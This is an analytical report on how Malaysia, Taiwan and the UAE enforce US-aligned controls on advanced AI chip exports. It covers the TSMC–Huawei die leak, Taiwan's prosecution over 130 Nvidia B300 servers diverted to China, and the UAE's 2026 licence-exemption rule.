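Seizures are also poor evidence of whether honest traders follow the rule. The number of notices MITI receives, and of permits it grants and refuses, would be better evidence. A steady flow of applications would suggest that exporters accept the ministry's broad reading of the directive. Very few applications could mean that exporters are relying on the narrow reading, or that few such chips lawfully leave Malaysia.

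The outcome in court is the least certain part of Malaysia's enforcement. When customs announced each seizure, it was still investigating and had called in a Malaysian company that had handled the shipment. If prosecutors bring charges under section 12, a defendant could argue that he had no reason to connect the servers with weapons of mass destruction and therefore had no duty to notify anyone. Prosecutors could answer that the buyer was involved in a weapons programme, since dealing with such a buyer is itself a restricted activity. But they would need to know who the buyer was, and the evidence would probably be abroad. A charge of false declaration looks much easier to prove, because the boxes contained AI servers and the papers described something else.

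Some cases may never reach a judge because offenders can pay to settle certain offences under the Act, but it is unclear whether section 12 offences are among them. The maximum fine for a company under section 12 is 20 million ringgit, less than half the value of the servers that customs seized in October, so losing the goods may be the heavier penalty.

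## Taiwan: Huawei, SMIC and the server prosecutions

Unlike Singapore and Malaysia, which police a trade in chips made elsewhere, Taiwan is home to TSMC, which makes the chips, and is where Supermicro and others sell many of the finished servers. Advanced hardware has leaked from Taiwan to China in two different ways. First, chips that TSMC made for a Chinese customer ended up in processors sold by Huawei, the Chinese technology company at the centre of US controls. Later, a small Taiwanese company allegedly bought 130 Nvidia servers by promising to keep them in Taiwan, and 74 of them reached China.

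### Permits for strategic high-tech goods

Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act requires exporters to get a permit for "strategic high-tech commodities". These are goods on a control list, which Taiwan largely takes from the European Union's list of civilian goods with military uses, and unlisted goods meant for weapons of mass destruction or missiles. The International Trade Administration, part of the economy ministry, runs the system, and applicants must state who will use the goods and for what. Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations or of the main groups of countries that agree on control lists, so it follows their lists by choice.

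An exporter who sends controlled goods to a "restricted area" without a permit can face up to five years in prison. North Korea and Iran are restricted areas for controlled goods in general, but China is restricted only for certain chipmaking equipment. In most other cases an exporter without a permit risks a fine or a temporary ban on trading.

Taiwan's export control list follows the EU's, and Malaysia's trade ministry pointed out in March 2025 that the EU did not control AI chips. In *輝達員工涉AI晶片走私案 九人遭起訴凸顯管控挑戰*, a report on the server case, 何 (2026) states that exporting the servers from Taiwan to China was not in itself illegal in Taiwan, although US rules still applied to them.

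Taiwan also keeps its own entity list, under which the buyer determines whether an export needs a permit. Goods on the control list need a permit anyway, so a listing probably matters most for goods that are not clearly on it. An exporter who sells to a listed company can no longer plausibly claim to have had no reason to worry about the buyer, and officials can review the sale before the goods leave. Until June 2025 the list mattered little to the chip industry, because it did not include the Chinese companies that most wanted Taiwanese technology.

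### TSMC-made chips in Huawei processors

Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. TSMC made the early Ascend chips. In 2020 the United States extended its export controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei, and TSMC says it has not supplied the company since September of that year. Huawei then had to rely mainly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, which cannot buy the most advanced production machines.

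In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC. TSMC reported the matter to the US Commerce Department. Reuters then reported that TSMC had traced a matching design to an order from the Chinese chip designer Sophgo and had stopped supplying the company. Sophgo, which is affiliated with the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

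The matching design is strong evidence that the chips in Huawei's processor came from Sophgo's order, but it does not show how they got there. Sophgo could have ordered them for Huawei from the start, or somebody else could have passed them on. BIS nevertheless added Sophgo and several affiliates to the US Entity List in January 2025.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that government officials had put the number of dies at more than two million, all of them now with Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon on which a chip's circuits are printed. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, gave Reuters an estimate of nearly three million.

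Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, combines two of these dies, so two million would make a million processors if none failed during assembly. Allen's industry sources put the survival rate at about 75 percent, which would leave 750,000. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. On those figures, the TSMC dies equaled almost four years of Huawei's own output. No server-smuggling case in Singapore, Malaysia or Taiwan involves nearly as many chips, although a single Nvidia B300 is far more powerful than a 910C.

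#### What TSMC and Washington did

Besides cutting off Sophgo, TSMC told Chinese customers in November 2024, after an order from the Commerce Department, that it would stop making their most advanced AI chips. It also reviewed its other customers. In January 2025 the *South China Morning Post* reported that TSMC had dropped PowerAIR, a Singapore company, over a suspected breach of export controls. The same month BIS introduced stricter checks for chip foundries.

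Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a US penalty of $1 billion or more, since BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the transactions that broke the rules. The largest penalty BIS had imposed on its own until then was $300 million, on the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023, also for supplying Huawei. Neither BIS nor TSMC had announced a penalty when Taiwan listed Huawei that June.

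TSMC says that it is cooperating and that a foundry has limited knowledge of where its customers' chips end up. The second point is true but only a partial defence. BIS can impose a civil penalty without proving that a company knew it was breaking the rules. Heim argued that TSMC should not have made this chip for any company based in China, because the design was evidently for AI and the risk of diversion was obvious. A foundry also knows more than a server seller because it has the customer's design files, and TSMC had itself made Huawei's earlier Ascend chips.

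Under Taiwanese criminal law, TSMC looks more like a victim of deception than a suspect. The main sanctions available for the largest leak of the period were therefore American, and they threatened TSMC, Taiwan's most important company.

### The listing of Huawei and SMIC

On 10 June 2025 Taiwan's International Trade Administration added 601 parties to its entity list. They were based in China, Russia, Iran, Pakistan and Myanmar, and included Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. The administration cited weapons proliferation and other national security concerns.

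Huawei had been on the US Entity List since 2019 and SMIC since 2020. Taiwan's listing changed almost nothing for chips made at TSMC, because US law already forbade their sale to either company without a licence. It made a difference for goods and services that contain too little American technology for US rules to apply. Bloomberg had reported in 2023 that several Taiwanese companies were working on Huawei-linked chip plants in China, including by building clean rooms and supplying chemicals. When the listing came, Bloomberg expected it to cut off part of Huawei's and SMIC's access to Taiwanese building technology, materials and equipment.

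A listing under Taiwanese law also gives local officials their own grounds to act. A Taiwanese customs officer who finds strategic goods addressed to SMIC can now ask for a Taiwanese permit, whereas a Singaporean officer has no basis for stopping a sale just because the buyer is on a US list.

Taiwan had its own grievances against SMIC. In March 2025 its Investigation Bureau accused the company of using a firm registered in Samoa as a front to recruit engineers in Taiwan. SMIC denied it. A law passed in 2022 lets courts impose up to 12 years in prison for taking core chip technology to China. The listing therefore seems to be at least as much a part of Taiwan's campaign to keep its engineers and methods at home as a favour to Washington.

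The listing came eight months after TSMC cut off Sophgo, too late to recover any dies already delivered. Listing Huawei earlier would not have stopped the original orders either, because TSMC's customer was Sophgo. In server sales too, the buyer on paper can be a small, little-known local firm.

### How 130 servers passed the suppliers' checks

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city near Taipei, brought charges over the purchase of 130 Supermicro servers by Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server trader. The servers contained Nvidia's B300 chips, which are well above the limits for legal sale to China. At the usual eight chips per server, the order would have come to about 1,040 chips.

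Nvidia and Supermicro had rules that should have prevented the sale. Buyers had to be on a whitelist and could not resell the servers. For orders of eight or more servers, staff had to visit the site where the buyer would install them, according to a report by Taiwan's Central News Agency (王, 2026, *搭載輝達晶片伺服器銷中獲利逾6億 台灣分公司經理等8人起訴*). Prosecutors say the group got past each check with help from people who worked for the suppliers.

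The fullest account of the scheme is 葉 (2026), *輝達伺服器流入中國手法曝！機房、文件全造假 9人分工騙審查*. Prosecutors say that in February 2025 Flying Tiger's managers took control of a company in Japan to use as a transit point, then got Flying Tiger onto Supermicro's whitelist. By July they knew of a Chinese buyer. A Supermicro sales manager named Lin allegedly explained Supermicro's review process to them so they could prepare the right documents, and put them in touch with Nvidia.

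Flying Tiger bought the servers through Albatron Technology, an authorised Supermicro distributor, which advanced the money. This spared Flying Tiger questions about its finances that it would have had trouble answering, since, according to prosecutors, the payment came from a Chinese company.

On 8 September 2025 Flying Tiger's general manager filled in Supermicro's end-user statement. He declared that Flying Tiger was the final user and would install the servers in Taiwan, and he promised to respect US export controls. Two days later, staff of Nvidia and Supermicro inspected the machine room that Flying Tiger claimed to be renting from Chief Telecom, a data-centre operator. Flying Tiger produced a price quotation instead of a lease. Several of the alleged conspirators joined the inspection, together with colleagues who knew nothing of the plan.

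The room had far too little rack space, power and network capacity for 130 servers. Nvidia lists the power draw of its own B300 server at roughly 14 kilowatts, so 130 of them would need almost 2 megawatts before cooling. An inspector with the building's electrical specifications could have ruled the site out in minutes. Prosecutors say Nvidia's manager instead emailed his superiors that the check was complete and asked them to approve the order.

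| Accused | Position | Alleged part |
|---|---|---|
| Chang | Senior partner manager, Nvidia Taiwan | Reported the site check as complete and hid the buyer's weak finances and Chinese funding |
| Lin | Senior sales manager, Supermicro Taiwan | Explained the review process and helped to get Nvidia's allocation |
| Wang | Senior sales manager, Supermicro Taiwan | Found out during the second delivery and took a share of the profit |
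| Lu | General manager, Albatron | Put the order through his company, which advanced the money |
| Tsai | Project manager, Chief Telecom | Made it look as if Flying Tiger was renting a suitable room |
| Chen | General manager, Flying Tiger | Signed the false end-user statement |

Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* cites the trade newspaper Digitimes, which described a compliance system "defeated from the inside". If the allegations are true, stricter paperwork would have made little difference. Nvidia let a manager who dealt with partners vouch for a partner's order, and Supermicro's representative on the visit was a salesman. An inspector with nothing to gain from the sale would have been a much better safeguard.

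### Where the servers went

Supermicro was to deliver the servers in three stages. Of the 74 in the first two, 50 went to China through Indonesia, eight through Japan and Hong Kong, and 16 directly, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). The 56 in the third stage never left Taiwan. Customs had noticed irregularities in the shipment, according to 何's *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人* (2026). The exporters had declared Japan as the destination.

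The 16 direct shipments are surprising because the exporters did not use a stopover. Servers going from Taiwan to China may have attracted little attention as long as Taiwanese law did not clearly require a permit for them. If so, the scheme's most important lies were those told to Nvidia and Supermicro.

The coast guard discovered the scheme by chance while pursuing a drugs case (三立新聞網's *意外抓到內鬼！輝達、美超微高層串通「偷賣AI伺服器輸中國」海撈6億* (2026)). After the first raids, officers searched Supermicro's Taiwan office, Albatron and Chief Telecom on 29 June 2026 (王's *輝達晶片伺服器銷中港澳 檢搜美超微等3公司聲押3人* (2026)). They searched Chang's home and office on 24 July. By 28 July seven people were in custody, and a judge had barred Chang from receiving visitors (TechNews' *內鬼抓到了！涉嫌走私輝達高階 AI 晶片至中國，輝達經理羈押禁見* (2026)).

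### The charges, and whether there were eight defendants or nine

The Central News Agency reported eight indictments and AP reported nine. Both figures are defensible because prosecutors indicted nine people but charged only eight over the server exports. Those eight face charges of breach of trust and forgery, while the ninth is charged only with siphoning money from a distributor, according to *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026).

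The ninth defendant is probably a businessman named Ho. Prosecutors accuse Ho, Lu and Lin of taking NT$39 million (about US$1.2 million) from Albatron and have charged all three under the Securities and Exchange Act (三立新聞網's *輝達資深經理、美超微內鬼助攻！非法轉賣B300伺服器到中國起訴9人* (2026)). Lu and Lin also appear in the account of the server scheme, but Ho does not. A tenth suspect, also named Chen, allegedly controlled Flying Tiger and resold the 74 servers. Police were still looking for him when prosecutors filed the charges.

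None of the reported charges is for exporting without a permit, and none relies on the entity list. Breach of trust is an offence against an employer or client, committed when someone who manages their affairs betrays that duty for gain and causes harm. The alleged victims are therefore the companies whose staff approved a sale that company rules forbade. Singapore has charged only people and companies on the buyers' side. Taiwan is also pursuing the supplier's employees, which matters because any lie by Flying Tiger would have failed if the people checking it had done their jobs.

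Prosecutors have asked for the legal maximum of five years in prison for Chang and three others. They call Chang the central figure in releasing the servers and say he played down his role and tried to shift the blame. They want lenient sentences for Ho and Lu, who confessed and cooperated.

### Nvidia's objection and the state of the case

Chang evidently has not confessed, since prosecutors complain about his attitude, but he has said little in public about his defence. Nvidia, his employer, privately told Taiwanese officials that it disagreed with the charges against him and asked TSMC for advice, which TSMC declined to give, according to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia pressed Taiwan over indicted manager*. The story came from Bloomberg. The Keelung prosecutors said they knew nothing of any such approach (三立新聞網, *高階AI晶片外流中國！台籍資深經理被收押 輝達被爆曾求助台灣官員*, 2026), so there is no sign that it affected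 the case. In August Nvidia had said publicly that it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations quickly.

Nvidia's view could matter in court. To convict Chang of betraying his employer, prosecutors need to show that he broke his duty and that this harmed somebody. Nvidia was paid for its chips, so if it testifies that Chang followed its procedures as he understood them, a judge may doubt that there was a victim. Prosecutors can reply that the sale exposed Nvidia to US penalties and that Chang knew the controls well. They could also emphasise the harm to Supermicro, which has been more willing to blame its own people. It told AP that the arrests of two former employees resulted from its cooperation with the authorities.

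On 4 December 2026 Nvidia postponed its quarterly report because of an independent inquiry concerning Jensen Huang, its former chief executive. The company said it was also reviewing whether products shipped from Taiwan had broken US export rules and how that might affect its accounts. *엔비디아 대만 법인 직원 등 AI칩 中 밀수출로 기소돼* (정, 2026) attributes this account to the Japanese news agency Kyodo, which thought the review might be connected to the Keelung case. If Nvidia finds that the 74 servers broke US rules, it will be harder for the company to keep defending the manager who cleared them.

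The same report, dated 7 December, describes the defendants as indicted and mentions no verdict. All the accounts of how the scheme worked come from the prosecution, and no court has tested them yet.

### Why Taiwan has more reason to act than Singapore or Malaysia

Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States is Taiwan's main supplier of weapons and the only country likely to come to its defence. A Taiwanese official who stops an AI server on its way to China may be keeping it from a military that trains to invade Taiwan. Taiwan therefore has its own reason to stop diversion, as the UAE had with Iran's nuclear programme, whereas Singapore and Malaysia mainly want Chinese investment.

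Taiwan also has less to lose by offending Beijing, because China has already cut off official contact with Taiwan's government and sends military aircraft near the island almost daily. But Taiwan's companies still sell a great deal to China, and many have factories there, which probably helps explain why the government took until 2025 to list Huawei and SMIC.

Investigators can gather evidence more easily where the hardware is made. Singapore's police spent more than a year asking for records relating to Supermicro, while Keelung's prosecutors could search the company's Taiwan office and question its staff. Local investigators also had access to the emails, the end-user statement, the empty machine room and most of the suspects. The prosecutors went from raids to indictments in about three months.

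Taiwan and the United States have an agreement on sharing evidence in criminal cases but no extradition treaty. To try Chang for breaking US export law, US prosecutors would probably have to wait for him to leave Taiwan. Anyone who stays there is likely to face only Taiwanese penalties.

The United States has strong leverage over Taiwan, but using it is awkward. A $1 billion US fine would hurt TSMC, which the United States depends on for nearly all of its best AI chips and is urging to build more factories in Arizona. US officials therefore have good reason to settle such matters quietly, which they would not have with a trading company in Dubai.

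### Whether the penalties deter

Prosecutors put the illegal profit on the 74 servers at US$21.2 million, or about US$287,000 each. At the same margin, the full 130 would have earned about US$37 million. Yet the maximum sentence for breach of trust in Taiwan is five years in prison. The maximum is 20 years for server fraud in Singapore, 10 years for knowingly breaking Malaysia's notice rule, and 20 years for deliberately violating US export law.

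Five years is low compared with the penalties for other crimes in Taiwan. Stealing more than NT$5 million from a listed company carries three to ten years under the Securities and Exchange Act. If the court applies that provision, Lin could face a heavier sentence for allegedly taking part in the theft of NT$39 million from Albatron than for helping to send 74 of Nvidia's best servers to China. Taking chipmaking secrets to China can bring 12 years. Taiwanese law punishes the loss of Taiwanese technology far more severely than the resale of an American company's product, even when TSMC made the chips inside.

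The penalties may still deter the people the scheme most needed. Chang and Lin had well-paid jobs at two of the industry's best-known companies. Both have spent time in custody, and Lin has lost his job. A sales manager elsewhere who hears about the case will probably hesitate before vouching for a machine room he knows is too small. The threat is much weaker for an organiser like the missing Chen, who allegedly made the money and was out of reach when the others were indicted. Taiwan's courts can confiscate criminal profits only if they can find them.

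The chance of getting caught usually matters at least as much as the length of the sentence. The evidence here is discouraging, because over half the servers had reached China before anyone intervened, and the investigation began as a drug case. But Taiwan kept 56 servers, which hold about 450 B300s. This is a direct loss to the Chinese buyer, and Singapore's fraud charges have not caused a comparable one.

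The simplest improvement would be to put AI servers on Taiwan's own control list and treat China as a restricted area for them, as it already is for certain chipmaking machines. Prosecutors would then no longer have to show that Nvidia was betrayed, and Nvidia's opinion of the charges would matter much less. Customs officers could also check for a permit before the first delivery left, and the 16 direct shipments would have been the easiest to stop.

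## The United Arab Emirates: from licence limits to licence-free chips

Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia have each had to account for particular servers that smugglers moved or tried to move, while the UAE has had to persuade Washington that very large numbers of chips would be safe there. Its government wants Abu Dhabi to become a world centre for AI, with US chips running in local data centres. US officials have therefore worried less about chips being smuggled out than about who owns those data centres, who rents the machines inside them, and what other business the owners do with China. In late 2023 the United States almost stopped sending the UAE its best chips, but by July 2026 it was letting selected buyers there have them without a licence.

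### G42's Chinese ties and the limits of 2023

Most of the worry was about G42, a state-backed AI company in Abu Dhabi with 20,000 employees, according to the research institute AGSI. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. G42 had bought equipment from Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies.

When the Biden administration expanded its chip controls in late 2023, it effectively barred Nvidia's flagship chips from the UAE and Saudi Arabia, according to *Trump's AI thaw*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations. US officials feared that chips sent to either country could end up in China, directly or through a third party. The legal mechanism, which had little to do with China, was a BIS licence requirement for countries in Country Group D:4. BIS uses that group for concerns about missile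 technology, and the UAE was already in it.

The limits also had drawbacks for Washington. They halted or delayed important projects in the Gulf, where Chinese suppliers offered AI platforms with few or no conditions. Refusing a licence could therefore have left G42 more dependent on Huawei.

In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the *Financial Times* that the company could not work with both the United States and China and was phasing out Chinese hardware. G42 began replacing its Huawei equipment, according to Vandenbroeck, and in February 2024 Xiao said that its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. The timing suggests that the chip limits pushed G42 to make these changes, because it needed American approval to get the best Nvidia hardware and its Chinese ties made approval harder to win.

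Some of that break is easy to check, because a share sale leaves records and an inspector can see whose equipment is in a rack. It is harder to establish who the company's contractors and cloud customers are, or who owns them. Elizabeth Dent argues in The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (2026) that G42's past links to China raise questions that diplomatic assurances cannot settle. She wants independent verification of the company's operations, ownership, partnerships and access to sensitive technology.

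Microsoft's investment in G42 was an early attempt to make G42's promises enforceable. In April 2024 Microsoft agreed to invest $1.5 billion, and its president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the two companies said that security assurances backed the deal, and described these as a binding agreement they had drawn up in close consultation with both governments. Microsoft therefore had a contract with G42 and a board seat, neither of which BIS has. But as G42's investor and business partner, Microsoft stood to lose money if it reported a serious breach.

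### The May 2025 accord and the first large licences

The Trump administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, just before the president travelled to the Gulf. In Abu Dhabi, the two governments agreed a framework for AI cooperation and announced a very large data centre campus, which G42 would build and operate with several US companies. The UAE promised to match its investment at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. G42 stood to receive far more computing power than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*.

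David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, dismissed fears that the chips would leak to China. He said a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with the risk, and that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", according to The National (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, worried instead that the deal could undermine efforts to build AI in the United States.

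Sacks was right that a rack of servers would be hard to remove unnoticed from a guarded campus, but theft from a well-run data centre was probably the smallest of the risks. Size did not stop the smugglers in Taiwan a few months later, and a Chinese company can rent a server in Abu Dhabi over the internet without moving anything.

The accord did not remove the licence requirement, and licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department finally authorised exports of 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain, enough to fill a 100-megawatt data centre in each country, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). In earlier discussions, G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year.

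Commerce reportedly pressed the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges before it authorised the sales, and it attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The State Department hinted at continuing doubts about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, about two years after Xiao said G42 was choosing the American side. Just Security thinks those doubts may have reflected G42's reported ties to Huawei. By July 2026 only a first batch of chips, of undisclosed size, had reached G42.

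By then war had also put the campus at risk. Iran had responded to US and Israeli strikes by attacking the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March.

### The July 2026 rule

On 10 July 2026, BIS changed the UAE's status with immediate effect. The Federal Register published the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), four days later. BIS did not seek public comment first, because the law exempts such rules from that step.

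BIS moved the UAE from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, to the favoured group A:5. Exporters to A:5 countries can use a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization to ship many military, space and dual-use goods without applying for a licence each time, if they meet certain conditions. Exports to the UAE qualify only if BIS has approved the recipient.

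BIS treated AI chips separately. At the time, it enforced its licence requirement for advanced chips only for Chinese-owned firms and for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that were not also in A:5 or A:6. Moving the UAE from D:4 to A:5 would have let every company there without a Chinese parent buy these chips without a licence. BIS avoided this by keeping the requirement for the UAE and exempting a list of approved recipients.

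An ordinary company in Dubai still needs a US licence for a server full of B300s, a point that much of the commentary missed. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* contrasts the rule with press coverage that described advanced computing hardware as licence-free for the whole country.

#### Who may receive chips without a licence

| Recipient | AI chips without a licence | Strategic Trade Authorization | Limits |
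|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the defence ministry and armed forces | Yes | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Core42, G42's cloud computing company | Yes | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No expiry date |
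| MGX | No | No | BIS intends to review its licence applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | No | No | May ask BIS for approval |

The first category may be the widest, because BIS does not list the agencies that qualify or say whether the governments of individual emirates such as Dubai count. It does exclude state-owned corporations, which carry out much of the UAE government's technology policy.

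G42 and Core42 have until 6 April 2027 to "become U.S. companies", or they must apply to keep their approval. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, but BIS does not define a US company in the rule or state how much ownership or control must change hands. The rule also does not require G42 to return chips received before the deadline. The two companies can therefore import hardware for almost nine months before they have to meet the condition that is supposed to make them trustworthy.

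Other companies can ask BIS to add them to the list. The commerce secretary must consult the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser and decide within 30 days. BIS will assess each applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its record of doing so. The Defense and Energy departments, which vote on additions to the Entity List, have no stated role in these approvals.

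An exporter can ship chips without a licence only if the ultimate consignee, the party that finally receives them, and all the end-users are approved. Core42 can therefore receive a server this way for its own data centre, but not for resale to a private company in Sharjah. For goods shipped under the Strategic Trade Authorization, the rule explicitly allows purchasers and intermediate consignees that are not on the list. The exemption for chips likewise depends on the ultimate consignee and the end-users, so an unapproved trading company may be able to buy or handle the servers on the way. Smugglers in the Singapore and Taiwan cases allegedly worked through such companies, so requiring an approved recipient is a useful safeguard only if somebody confirms that the servers arrived.

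#### The favourable review promised to MGX

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company that G42 and the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala set up in 2024, is not on the approved list. But BIS says in the rule that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers going to the UAE.

MGX therefore still has to apply for licences, and BIS can still attach conditions or refuse. But other applicants have no such promise, and BIS does not explain why MGX deserves one. An official who doubted an MGX application would have to argue against a policy the agency had already published.

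#### What recipients and exporters must still do

The approval covers chips sent to the UAE or transferred between parties there. US re-export rules would apply again if G42 sent them on to a data centre in another country. The exemption also does not cover chips bought for sites outside the UAE, although Just Security writes that G42 can now buy millions of chips and build huge data centres "at home and abroad".

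BIS also states that an approved company remains subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts dangerous uses and particular users. G42, for example, may not pass chips to a company on the Entity List without a licence. Exporters must still screen the other parties, check the end use, comply with sanctions and keep records, according to a summary by Conventus Law.

These duties apply to exports in general. The rule does not require G42 or Core42 to report how many chips they hold, name their cloud customers or admit inspectors on a schedule. BIS imposed security and reporting requirements on the November 2025 shipments through licence conditions, which it cannot attach to shipments that need no licence. The governments may have privately agreed further safeguards under the 2025 framework, but BIS does not mention any.

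Across all the goods affected, BIS expected the change to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year and save applicants $950 in paperwork, so the rule relieved exporters of very little routine work. It matters to the UAE because the orders are large and no longer have to wait for individual American decisions.

### The reasons BIS gave

In its explanation, BIS first wrote that the United States and the UAE had worked together for decades against Iran and its allies Hamas, Hezbollah and the Houthis. It added that the United States had named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024 and that the UAE had played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. BIS then cited commercial ties, noting that the UAE is the largest US trading partner in the Middle East, a logistics hub where many American companies have offices, and the source of more than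 $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States.

Third, BIS called the UAE a regional leader in controlling strategic trade and noted that its own export control officer in the country works with local authorities to stop illicit buyers from exploiting the UAE's status and transport links.

BIS does not name China as a diversion risk in its explanation, although the United States had limited the UAE's chips because of fear of China. BIS also gives no example of the UAE stopping a shipment, punishing a company or inspecting a data centre. If enforcement had been the main reason for the upgrade, BIS would have had good reason to include such an example.

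The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), opens by crediting the UAE's defence partnership and its support for US security interests. It later mentions the UAE's "commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of sensitive U.S. technology". Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also linked the change to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy and to the revenue it could bring American technology companies.

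BIS may have had classified reasons for confidence, and the upgrade probably required some kind of working control system. But the published case supports the view that the UAE earned its new status as a military ally and investor, with enforcement making the decision easier to defend.

### The dispute over what Washington got in return

Just Security argues that the United States gave up control over computing power, one of its most valuable assets, and got little visible in return. The UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The administration responds that the UAE reaffirmed its 2025 promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. Those investments may be worth a great deal of money, but reaffirming the promise is not a new concession. The UAE's military help is more substantial, but the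 UAE had already given it, so in that respect the rule looks more like a reward for past help than a bargain.

The second complaint is about oversight. The earlier licences had limited China's ability to use UAE data centres remotely, but those limits no longer applied to chips that approved companies received without a licence. Just Security also expects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, to become harder to protect from theft. BIS points to its officer in the country and to the UAE's own controls. An officer can ask to visit a data centre, but this does not replace a licence condition, which can legally require regular reports.

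G42's promised conversion into a US company is a better answer. American owners would have more to fear from US penalties, and the US government could more easily demand records from them. But ownership doesn't show who is using a chip, and the defendants in Taiwan included employees of two American companies, Nvidia and Supermicro.

Critics also suspect a conflict of interest. MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty Financial and meant to stay worth one dollar. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that President Trump's family has ties to World Liberty. The issuer of such a token normally invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest, which would be $80 million a year if all $2 billion of the tokens stayed in circulation and the reserves earned 4 percent. Senator Elizabeth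 Warren, a Democrat, attacked the rule and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it.

A second financial link predates the November 2025 licences. Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and G42's chairman, bought a share worth $500 million in a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had set up with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy.

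The order of events does not prove that anyone traded chips for money. The administration had strategic reasons to favour the UAE, and it kept G42 waiting for most of its chips for more than a year after the accord, which would be surprising if there had been a trade. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain. BIS singled out the company for favourable treatment, although its general case for the UAE would apply equally to many Emirati companies. The financial links also damage the policy, because a later administration could cite them as grounds for reversing it.

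### What the UAE itself has done

The UAE controls strategic goods under a 2021 decree-law that replaced its 2007 export control law. In the July rule, however, BIS does not mention an Emirati permit for AI chips like the one Malaysia introduced in 2025. Singapore has charged people, and officers in Malaysia and Taiwan have held back servers. The American case for the UAE rests instead on its general control system, its cooperation with BIS and G42's choice of suppliers.

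The UAE may have stopped some diversion without publicising it, since its officials were already wary of publicity in the Iran cases. Unpublicised enforcement may satisfy US officials who see the intelligence, but outsiders cannot judge it, and it is less likely to deter smugglers who never hear of it.

The US government has meanwhile continued to act against parties in the UAE. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), an October rule, added 29 entries: 19 under China, nine under Turkey and one under the UAE.

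The UAE's most recent public commitment is the San Francisco Declaration, which it signed on 15 November 2026 along with the United States and eight other countries or partners. According to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026), the declaration sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure AI supply chains depend on and why they need protection. It proposes five working groups, on subjects including supply chains and security. As the State Department describes it, the declaration is a plan for cooperation, and it is not clear that it requires any signatory to inspect data centres or prosecute smugglers.

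### The UAE after the November 2026 rule

Four days later, BIS's new rule took effect. It added licence requirements for Singapore and Malaysia, which had both acted publicly against server smuggling, but not for the UAE. Most private companies in the UAE already needed a licence, which narrows the contrast a little. But G42, a UAE company, can import the best chips without a licence, and Malaysia has no equivalent local company.

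Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes mentions withdrawing the UAE's approvals. The rule still affects G42 through its worldwide control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. BIS put that control in part 744 of the regulations, which it had said in July would still bind approved companies, so being on the approved list does not exempt G42 from the new requirement.

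A licence is now needed to send chips to a data centre that will supply Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H200s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. The limit applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work between them. Operators already above the limit must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses what shoppers or social media users see next, are exempt.

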